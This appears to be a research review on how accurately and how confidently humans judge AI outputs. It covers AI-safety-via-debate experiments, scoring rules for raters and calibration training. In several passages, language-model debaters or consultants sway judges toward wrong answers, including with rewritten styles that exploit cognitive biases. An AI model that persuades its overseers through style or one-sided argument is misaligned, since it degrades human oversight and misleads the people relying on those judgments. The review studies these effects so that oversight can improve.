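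Debate lowered the Brier score by 0.041, of which 0.023 came from a higher share of correct verdicts and 0.018 from better calibration or resolution. Judges may have achieved this without adjusting their confidence at all. Someone who said 80% before and after every debate would have improved by about the same amount, because accuracy rose towards 80%.

Consultancy, in which judges hear an argument for only one side, made the judges' calibration much worse. Their accuracy barely changed, but their Brier score rose to 0.335, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

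These comparisons assume that the researchers scored each rating as the probability that the verdict was right, which is how they plotted their calibration curves. Some judges probably used low ratings to mean that they were guessing. Read as a probability, a rating of 30% on a true-or-false question would mean that the judge expected to be wrong, but judges whose initial rating was 40% or lower were right about half the time (57% before debates and 49% before consultancies, calculated from the published figures). This ambiguity inflates the Brier scores somewhat, but it can't explain the overconfidence that the curves show after both procedures, because that was greatest for ratings above 80%.

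Hearing an opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct verdicts. Among judges with mainstream views, wrong verdicts were corrected in 15.5% of debates and 15.4% of consultancies, but correct verdicts became wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When these judges started wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0 points after a consultancy and 9.9 after a debate. For the sceptical judges, debate's advantage in accuracy was under five points and not statistically significant.

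Consultants were highly persuasive even when they were wrong. Across both groups, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

All the judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. This complicates the comparison, because the debate judges had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. The selection didn't produce judges who knew more about COVID-19, since the two sets of sessions began with similar accuracy and Brier scores.

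### People who judge a single debate

Two studies from October 2026 avoided this problem by giving each participant only one debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about technologies that few of them would know well, such as "mirror life". Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for roughly half of the participants to start with a false belief about the technology in general.

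Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debates and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancies. The rise in debates was statistically significant, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are unsure and answer afresh tend to drift back towards 50% whatever they have read. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, who would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven if they guessed at random. Alternatively, the debate may have corrected false beliefs that people would otherwise have kept. Still, the evidence that debate produced more accurate judges than consultancy is weak, because with groups of this size, chance would produce a final gap of nine points or more about a quarter of the time.

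To study confidence, Carro and colleagues pooled these judgements with those of people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Of the pooled judgements, 61.3% were correct. Accuracy was 74.0% for judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% for those at 85 or more, which made up 27.6% of the total. Judgements below 85 were correct about 56% of the time, so confidence helped to separate better judgements from worse ones.

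People who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right three times in four, which makes them at least ten points overconfident if the ratings are read as percentages. That reading is a little strict, because the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident. Raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 increased accuracy by only one point.

### When one side uses a manipulative style

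In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater could win by exploiting known biases in human judgement. Each of the 369 participants read a debate about a detective story without seeing the story itself. One model accused the real culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles, each aimed at a particular bias. The rewriting changed the presentation of the case far more than its content.

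The rewriting shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers gave the styles equally often to the accuser who was right and the one who was wrong, so this figure measures influence unrelated to the truth. The samples were too small to establish an effect for any one style. The researchers had tested every rewritten debate on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from styles that had already worked on a model, and a style picked at random might have a smaller effect.

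Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Fewer than half of the 107 who chose 6 or 7 had identified the culprit, and across the whole scale accuracy had no clear relation to confidence. Although the scale did not use percentages, these 107 participants were overconfident as a group, since guessing between the two suspects would be right about half the time. More confident participants were also slightly more likely to have chosen the side with the manipulative style, although that result was only just significant.

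The judges did badly even without the styles. Participants were right about 52% of the time overall and about 51% in the 72 sessions where neither side had been rewritten. The choice of suspects probably contributed more than the styles to the failure of confidence. Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the original puzzles had most strongly suspected. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest of the four stories to 29% on the hardest. A story that leads most readers to the wrong suspect is like one of Lichtenstein and colleagues' "deceptive" questions.

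The paper also reports that judges were correct more often when the truthful accuser spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). It treats this as an effect of speaking order. However, the same side always spoke first within each story, so the difference could equally be due to differences between the stories.

Every judge in this study heard both an accuser and an opponent. A manipulative style still had an effect of 8.6 points, so an opponent doesn't cancel it, but the same style might have moved judges further if no opponent had replied.

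### Why the results differ

The table sets the results side by side.

| Material and debaters | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Confidence after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction, GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | Too low |
| Science fiction, people | 84% | 74% | Too low below 90%, too high above |
| Science fiction, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Too high above 90% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | Too high, mostly above 80% |
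| Unfamiliar technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | Too high among the most confident |
| Detective stories, language models | 52% | Not tested | Too high among the most confident |

The most obvious difference is that only the science-fiction studies had verified quotations. Of the judges who answered Khan and colleagues' feedback survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The COVID-19 debaters could cite web pages, but the researchers had deliberately included pages with misinformation, and the judges couldn't look anything up.

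Khan and colleagues directly tested how much quotations matter, though only with a model as judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and it was highest when they could only quote. The same happened in consultancy. Verified quotations therefore help explain why judges of the science-fiction debates were so accurate. They explain less of debate's advantage over consultancy, since both procedures had them. No one has tested how removing quotations affects human judges' confidence.

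A quotation tool is useful only if decisive evidence exists and someone finds it. Every reader with unlimited time had agreed on the answers to the science-fiction questions, so the story usually contained evidence that answered the question. The detective stories left more room for interpretation, and the debates about unfamiliar technologies had no shared source. Carro and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

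The comparison of human debaters with GPT-4 is the best evidence on this point, because the stories and the quotation tool stayed the same while the debaters' skill at finding evidence changed. Debate's advantage in both accuracy and calibration largely disappeared with the weaker debaters. The detective stories provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Participants who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But nearly all of those who relied on physical evidence were judging the two easier stories, and physical evidence went with higher accuracy in only one of the two.

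The judges' selection and practice may also have improved their calibration. Khan and colleagues dropped some candidate judges before their main test, and Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters who learned the correct answer after each judgment. The two 2026 studies used online recruits who each judged one debate. The most careful judges also had the best evidence, and no study separates the two effects. Selection alone can't be enough, since the judges of the COVID-19 debates were also chosen for their careful reasoning and were still overconfident.

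Prior beliefs don't fully explain the poor calibration. They could explain some of it for the COVID-19 claims, on which judges were overconfident before reading any arguments. But the participants whose confidence was least reliable were judging fictional crimes they knew nothing about beforehand.

Styles aimed at human biases can't explain the general pattern either, because people also judged poorly in the detective debates, which contained no such styles. The 8.6-point shift also doesn't contradict the finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues made both sides more persuasive, so the side arguing for the true answer could use the extra skill to present better evidence, whereas Liu and colleagues gave only one side an advantage in style. A real debate between two equally capable models would be closer to Khan and colleagues' setup, unless training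 taught the debaters tricks that work equally well for true and false answers.

Difficulty may explain more about confidence than any of these. Judges become less accurate and more overconfident from the top of the table to the bottom. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern, called the hard–easy effect, in general-knowledge quizzes, where people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because someone who tends to report about 80% confidence whatever the task will look underconfident when 88% of their judgements are right and badly overconfident when 58% are.

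On this account, debate improves calibration chiefly by making questions easier, which raises accuracy to the level of confidence judges would have reported anyway. When debaters have little decisive evidence, accuracy stays low but judges remain confident. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of debate can therefore fail for another. When judges were at least 75% confident, 94% of their verdicts were right in the science-fiction debates, compared with 74% in the debates on unfamiliar technologies. An organisation that chose this threshold using the fiction debates and applied it to the technology debates would accept about four times as many mistakes per hundred verdicts as it expected.

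## How the way confidence is asked for and paid changes the answer

A confidence threshold such as 75% works only if raters report their actual confidence. The scale limits which confidence levels they can report, and the payment scheme may make some levels pay more than others. Either can make a well-calibrated rater look overconfident or hide overconfidence in a rater persuaded by the model's output.

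### Four scales

| Scale | Used by | A 97% belief becomes | Shows calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | Wen and colleagues | 100% | Roughly |
| 5 to 95% | Khan and colleagues | 95% | Yes, except near certainty |
| 0 to 100 | Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues | 97% | Yes, if raters treat it as a probability |
| 1 to 7 | Marusich and colleagues | 6 or 7 | No, only resolution |

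On the five-step scale, a rater who rounds to the nearest step reports 100% for any belief above 87.5%. If those beliefs are perfectly calibrated and evenly spread, about 94% of the judgements will be correct, so rounding alone makes the rater look about six points overconfident. Rounding can also exaggerate small changes in belief. For example, an argument that raises a belief from 86% to 89% moves the report from 75% to 100%.

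A scale that stops at 95% makes judges who are almost always right look underconfident. It also hides false certainty, because a judge who feels 100% sure gives the same report as one who means 95%. But the limit stops a few extreme reports from dominating the results. Log-odds, for example, are infinite at 0% and 100%. In two experiments on checking a model's answers, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) therefore changed reports of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before analysing them.

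The free scale avoids both problems but needs a clear question. Some of Rahman and colleagues' judges, for example, seem to have used low ratings to mean they were guessing. Michael and colleagues avoided this by having judges divide 100% between the two answers, so a judge who put 30% on one could see 70% on the other.

Some studies also let raters decline to judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people checking facts the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and counted it as incorrect. Choosing this option therefore lowered a rater's measured accuracy as much as a confident mistake did.

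### Why squaring the error makes honesty pay

Suppose a rater believes that an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and reports $r$. Under the quadratic rule, which the Brier score uses, the penalty is $(1-r)^2$ if the answer is correct and $r^2$ if it is wrong. The rater therefore expects a penalty of

$$E(r) = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

The slope of this curve is $2(r-p)$. It is negative when the report is below the belief and positive when it is above, so the expected penalty is smallest at $r = p$. Multiplying out gives

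$$E(r) = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The first term is the penalty that even an honest rater expects, and the second is the cost of misreporting.

The rule would no longer be proper if the penalty were the distance between report and outcome rather than its square. The rater's expected penalty would then be $p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + r(1-2p)$. When $p$ is above one half, this falls as $r$ rises, so a rater who was 51% sure would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 100%.

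Under the quadratic rule, raters lose very little money for small lies. If the largest possible penalty is $10, a rater who overstates a belief by ten percentage points loses an average of ten cents more than by reporting it honestly.

Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic rule, which is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A judge's score was $\log_2$ of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument. Placing 50% on the correct answer scored −1, and placing 1% on it scored −6.6. The screen showed judges what they would score under either outcome.

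Judges were paid by the hour regardless of their scores, so their incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard. The researchers asked them to maximise their average score, but a judge who mainly wanted to finish first might have gambled by reporting extreme confidence. The judges were still overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%. Since every judge was scored under the same rule, the study can't show whether they would have been worse without it.

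### A payment that rewards certainty

Wen and colleagues paid the raters who judged programs based on the combination of their verdict and confidence. The last three columns of the table show the average payment for raters with different chances of being right.

| Confidence in verdict | Right | Wrong | 50% chance | 75% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.00 | $7.00 | $8.60 |
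| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.50 | $3.90 |
| "Unsure" | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

With a chance $p$ of being right, a rater expects $1 + 8p$ dollars from claiming certainty and $2 + 2p$ from claiming 75%. Certainty pays better when

$$1 + 8p > 2 + 2p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Raters who pick the likelier of two verdicts have at least a 50% chance of being right, so to earn the most money they should always claim certainty. They also never have a financial reason to say "unsure", because claiming 75% pays at least as much even when the verdict is wrong.

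Wen and colleagues state that this payment scheme is not a proper scoring rule, but their raters don't seem to have chosen ratings to maximize their pay. After training on approval, wrong programs gained mostly 75% ratings, although a rater who was 75% sure could have doubled the expected payment by claiming certainty. For texts, raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 otherwise, with nothing extra for claiming certainty, yet 100% ratings of wrong answers increased. The payment therefore can't easily explain the rise in confidence, though it still makes the figures hard to read as probabilities.

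A quadratic rule with the same top and bottom payments would still pay $9 for a right answer and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence, but it would pay $8.50 or $4.50 at 75% and $7 for "unsure". Claiming certainty would then pay most on average only if the rater had more than an 87.5% chance of being right, and "unsure" would pay most only below 62.5%. An honest rater rounding to the nearest step would switch answers at the same two points.

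The quadratic payment rule encourages honesty but gives raters less reason to work. Someone who studies a program until they are 90% sure would earn $8.20 on average under either rule. Someone who doesn't read it could earn $7 by saying "unsure" under the quadratic rule, but at most $5 under the original one. The reward for careful work therefore falls from $3.20 to $1.20, so an employer who wanted both honesty and effort would have to raise the stakes.

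### Whether people respond to proper rules as the theory predicts

The proof that honesty pays best assumes that raters maximise their average earnings. Cautious raters may prefer a safer payment and move their reports towards 50%. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui proposed letting the report determine the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however they feel about risk.

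Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh (*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, 2022). The hidden outcome was either a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the chance of red. In the part of the task most relevant here, they only had to report that chance. The table shows the chance of winning $8 for several reports. The last column gives the overall chance when red has a probability of 80%.

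| Reported chance of red | Wins if red | Wins if blue | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Students who saw these payoffs misreported the chance 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who knew only that an honest report gave them the best chance of winning. The gap was wider when the true chance was not 50%, at 52.8% compared with 20.3%. More than half of the misreports by students who saw the payoffs fell between the true chance and 50%.

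The table suggests that students misreported because lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning on blue from 36% to 51%. Some students explained afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The students' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

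A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, but students still misreported 39.8% of the chances that were not 50%. In another group, students learned the payoffs gradually from feedback after each round, and their misreporting rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, confirmed the pull towards 50% but used the original data, so it is not independent evidence.

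Payment can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and improper rules produced better reports than no payment. The advantage may be smaller online, where many raters work. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared proper payment rules with unpaid reports there. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research blog's summary of their work, the theoretical benefits don't always produce better data. Based on the Pittsburgh results, the safest design is to use a proper rule, tell raters that honest reports earn them the most, and leave out the payoff table unless they ask for it.

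Hedging towards 50% could also mislead researchers studying persuasive outputs. A rater who is 90% sure of a polished wrong answer but reports 75% will look less overconfident, even though the answer persuaded them just as much. If payment lowers raters' average reported confidence, that alone doesn't show that their beliefs have improved.

### Paying raters without an answer key

An employer often doesn't know which outputs are correct, so it can't score a rater's confidence against the right answer. It can instead compare raters with each other, but paying them simply for agreeing encourages everyone to call every answer correct. In 2005 Nolan Miller and colleagues suggested using one rater's report to predict another's, then paying the first rater according to the prediction's accuracy, as measured by a proper scoring rule.

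A scheme by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh from 2013 is easier to follow. A rater gains a point for giving the same verdict as another rater on the same item, and loses a point if their verdicts on two different items match. The expected payment is

$$P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match on different items})$$

Raters who all say "correct" every time agree with each other on every item but earn nothing. They earn more only if their verdicts agree because of something in the item.

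Paying raters by comparing their judgments can reward them for agreeing about polish instead of correctness. When persuasive outputs mislead everyone else in the same way, it penalises the rater who notices. Suppose raters earn their match rate on shared items minus their match rate on different items. Half of a model's answers are correct and half are polished, with no connection between the two. Two raters accept every polished answer and reject the rest. They match on all shared items and on half the pairs of different items, so each earns half a point on average, the most this scheme can pay. A third rater checks every answer and is always right, but matches either of the others half the time on shared items and half the time on different ones, and so earns nothing on average.

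In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study preference annotation, where there may be no correct answer. In their model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. Comparing annotators with an expert is a slow way to detect carelessness. If 75% of people would prefer one response, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and an annotator who picks at random agrees 50% of the time, so it takes roughly a hundred such pairs to tell them apart reliably. The paper proposes instead checking whether annotators give the same answer when they judge a pair again, which can require fewer checks.

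They also compare ways of turning these checks into pay. If the bonus is proportional to measured quality, doubling the number of checks roughly halves what the employer loses by not observing quality directly. If the bonus is all-or-nothing, doubling the checks cuts that loss by only about 30%. Either contract can reward care, but repeated judgements can't reveal persuasion that sways the rater every time.

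### Judging before reading the argument

Even an ideal payment rule only gets raters to report what they believe, and a persuasive output can change that belief. Researchers have therefore tried changing the task. A change can improve resolution by helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones. It can also just make raters more cautious, which lowers their confidence in right and wrong answers alike and improves calibration only if they were already overconfident.

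Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others suggesting that having raters commit to a judgement before they see the model's can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. But raters may still abandon that judgement after hearing a one-sided argument. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the judge began with the correct verdict and the consultant argued against it. The judge ended with the correct verdict in only 49% of them.

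Across all consultancies, judges who started with a correct verdict abandoned it 26.7% of the time if their initial confidence was about 70 or higher, and 40.7% of the time if it was about 40 or lower.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people chose between two answers to hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They stated a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. The typical probability they gave its answer rose from 53% to 81%.

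Participants kept some ability to spot the model's errors, moving about half as far towards its answer when it was wrong as when it was right (0.80 versus 1.51 in log-odds). But their final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

Everyone in both experiments judged first, so neither experiment can show what effect this had. Some evidence suggests that judging first reduces reliance on AI, but none here shows that it improves calibration or resolution. It does let researchers measure how far an argument moved each rater.

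### Asking for reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people are overconfident because they neglect evidence against the answer they chose. Their volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options and gave a probability from 50 to 100% that their answer was right. In the first experiment, they answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, taking about three minutes a question.

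In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table compares each group with its own ordinary answers. Miscalibration is the reliability term of the Brier score.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence (points) | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 9.1 to 2.8 | 0.022 to 0.005 |
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 to 9.4 | 0.020 to 0.018 |
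| One against it | 7.4 to 5.2 | 0.015 to 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 to 5.7 | 0.012 to 0.006 |

The full list of reasons lowered mean confidence from 72.0% to 69.7% and also raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.9%. Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but that change was not statistically significant, so the experiment is good evidence for better calibration and only weak evidence for better resolution. Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement, though the second experiment found no sign that practice alone improved calibration.

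Writing a single reason has a smaller and less certain effect on calibration than later accounts suggest. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only writing a reason against one's answer improved calibration, because that was the only significant change in the second experiment. But miscalibration fell by the same 0.006 among people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it, so there is little evidence here that adding a supporting reason removes the benefit.

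People also found it hard to give reasons against their own answers. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in that group from the main analysis for writing only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people had to write both supporting and opposing reasons, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one.

*Known Unknowns* (2015), a paper on the causes of overconfidence, describes prompting people to consider the alternative and appointing a devil's advocate as successful remedies. But such prompts don't always work. Lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated.

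Raters of model outputs may have even more trouble, because they often know too little to think of an objection. As a substitute, Recchia and colleagues had half their participants read arguments for both answers, all written by a language model, before questioning GPT-3.5. These participants moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer than the others did (1.07 against 1.60 in log-odds). They were also right more often when GPT-3.5 was wrong, although that comparison was exploratory.

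The arguments made participants more cautious whether the model was right or wrong. The gap between how far they moved in the two cases did not change significantly, so there was no clear gain in resolution. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% without the arguments, which was not a significant improvement either. Their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. (Scores this high suggest that the researchers added up the error for both answers, which would double the usual scale.)

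Recchia and colleagues attribute the worse score to the model being right 75% of the time, which gave people who trusted it good reason to be confident. The same caution could have improved the score if the model had usually been wrong.

The experiment also offered a £6 bonus, which only half the participants knew about. Knowing about it made no clear difference to their accuracy or confidence. This is little evidence about scoring rules, because the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 did better on similar questions after imitating a participant's way of questioning, not on the participant's own probabilities.

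### Requiring a check before the verdict

Checking an answer should help when a wrong answer is likely to fail the check. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are correct and correct answers always pass. A pass then justifies 94% confidence if wrong answers pass 20% of the time, but only 79% if they pass 80% of the time. A rater who works hard on the weaker check may feel as sure as one who has done the stronger one.

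In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain $17.50 a question to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects. Participants stated a probability before and after reading each answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the answer online and gave a final probability. Half also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

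The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Among participants without the list, the research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer, but trusting GPT-4 more on every question would also have raised those odds on average. The research may have improved some judgements, but there is little sign it improved resolution, and it clearly did not make people more cautious.

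*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts. Their confidence rose with each part, but their accuracy did not increase significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

The help raters see while checking also affects their judgments. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with ten forms of help from an AI fact-checker. When the help included the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

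Jain and colleagues had people judge only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the lowest confidence, and accepted its verdict on the other 1,638. Accuracy over the full set was 89.3% when the people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. The published comparison doesn't include the raters' own confidence, so it doesn't show whether they became better calibrated. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

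## Training raters to know when they may be wrong

Raters learn little from practice about how reliable their confidence is unless someone tells them which judgements were wrong. Training can provide that feedback, but people use "training" to mean very different exercises.

| What raters learn | What they practise | What feedback they get | Part of the Brier score it could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
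| The scoring standard | Marking sample work | Experts' marks and reasons | Resolution |
| Stating probabilities | Giving a probability with each judgement | How often they were right at each level of confidence | Reliability (miscalibration) |
| Spotting misleading arguments | Judging outputs with known errors | Where the error was and what hid it | Resolution |

Only practice in stating probabilities directly targets calibration. The other exercises could improve raters' judgment but still leave them overconfident.

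### Learning the scoring standard

Psychologists who study how managers rate employees use a method called frame-of-reference training. Raters read descriptions of good and poor performance, rate practice cases, and then compare their ratings with those of experts. In a 1994 meta-analysis, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt estimated that the training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. In 2012 Sylvia Roch and colleagues estimated 0.50 from more than four times as many studies. Both gains are substantial, but "accuracy" here means closeness to the experts' ratings, so the training can pass on any bias the experts share, such as giving too much credit for length.

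Essay raters seem to gain less. In 1998 Sara Weigle compared the marks of eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after training. The training made the inexperienced raters more consistent with themselves, but some raters remained clearly harsher than others. Tom Lumley and Tim McNamara followed raters of a spoken English test over 20 months and found that the raters' harshness changed between sessions. They concluded in 1995 that the effects of training may not last long, so examiners need a new session before each round of marking.

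These measures of accuracy and consistency don't involve confidence. A rater who has learned the standard may tell good work from bad more reliably and still not know how often their verdicts are wrong.

### Feedback on stated probabilities

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the best-known attempt to train calibration. People answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated the probability that each answer was right. After each session, the researchers gave them several scores and a graph of their calibration, and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

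The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues, two of whom had run the training, suggested that people had learned simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. Such adjustments, like an analyst's rescaling, can correct the general level of confidence without helping anyone tell which judgements are wrong.

Feedback about resolution doesn't seem to improve it either. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts of football results in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. Forecasters given feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, but those given feedback on their resolution did not improve on any measure. Forecasters can learn from a low resolution score that their probabilities don't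 separate wins from losses, but not what to look for in a football team.

A research group led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran larger experiments in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The group randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning, which lasted less than an hour and covered, among other things, how to start from the frequency of similar past events. Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters'. These gains carried over to new material, since each question concerned a different political or economic event and many forecasts came months after the tutorial.

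A better Brier score could come from improved calibration, improved resolution or both. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite an analysis of the tournaments. In that analysis, training was associated with better calibration, mainly because forecasters became less overconfident. The forecasters had time to research each question and could revise their answers as news came in. A rater with three minutes to judge a long answer has less chance to apply advice about reasoning.

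### Better judgement or just lower numbers

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested some of their trained volunteers again three to twelve months later and reported the results in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). The volunteers answered 500 questions about populations, distances and dates, as did a group of untrained people and eight specialists in human judgement who had read the research on overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were two of the eight specialists.

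| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Specialists (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average bias | 6 points overconfident | 2–3 points underconfident | 7 points underconfident |
| Miscalibration | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given at 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Correct when 100% confident | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained volunteers were better calibrated than the other two groups and had largely stopped claiming certainty when they were wrong. This suggests the effects of the training lasted. The specialists had evidently tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident.

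However, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may simply have been lucky in the difficulty of the test. They split the questions into easy and hard halves by comparing the two numbers involved, since it is easier to say which of two cities is larger when the sizes differ greatly. They then measured how much confidence changed with difficulty:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{confidence on easy items} - \text{confidence on hard items}}{\text{accuracy on easy items} - \text{accuracy on hard items}}$$

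A score of 1 means that a person's confidence changes exactly as much as their accuracy. The specialists averaged 0.60, the untrained group 0.37 and the trained group 0.30. Accuracy across all the groups was 81% on the easy questions and 58% on the hard ones. The trained volunteers therefore raised their confidence by only about 7 points when accuracy rose by 24.

The researchers estimated that the trained volunteers would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% of the questions right. For untrained people, the figure was 78%. The trained group got 67% right both in their last training session and on this test. Training seems to have moved their confidence to a level that suited this difficulty. They would probably have been overconfident again on a much harder test and badly underconfident on a much easier one.

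Kelly and Mandel found more direct evidence that training can simply lower confidence. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course gave repeated tests with feedback and taught two techniques. In the first, analysts imagine they can try to win a prize either by betting on their answer or by spinning a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. If they would rather bet on their answer, their stated confidence is too low. In the second, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

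The analysts gave a range for each city's population that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. They also judged whether statements comparing two cities were true or false, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, only about 56% of the ranges contained the true figure, so the analysts were very overconfident on this task. On the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident by about 12 percentage points.

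After the course, the analysts' calibration on the ranges improved by about one standard deviation, but they became even more underconfident about the true-or-false statements, by 0.37 standard deviations. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The average ended near zero because opposite errors on the two tasks cancelled out, so it does not show near-perfect calibration.

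Without a control group, Kelly and Mandel can't rule out that practice caused some of the change. Most analysts took the second test within five days of the course, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Still, if the analysts had become better at sensing when they were wrong, their confidence should have risen on the statements and fallen on the ranges, but it fell on both. The course may be partly responsible, since it warned much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence.

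A similar course could help raters who accept too many persuasive wrong answers. But it could also make them needlessly doubt answers they can check easily, and their employer would then pay experts to recheck good work.

### Teaching the subject

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) tested whether one kind of training could improve both calibration and resolution. In the study, 84 American students who knew little about art history saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. After about 45 minutes of training, they judged 100 new slides. One group received graphs of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual advice, especially about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group heard a lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. A control group did an unrelated task.

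The table shows the results for the harder half of the slides.

| Training | Correct | Overconfidence (points) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own calibration graph | 56% to 58% | 18.8 to 10.6 | 0.048 to 0.039 | 0.293 to 0.259 |
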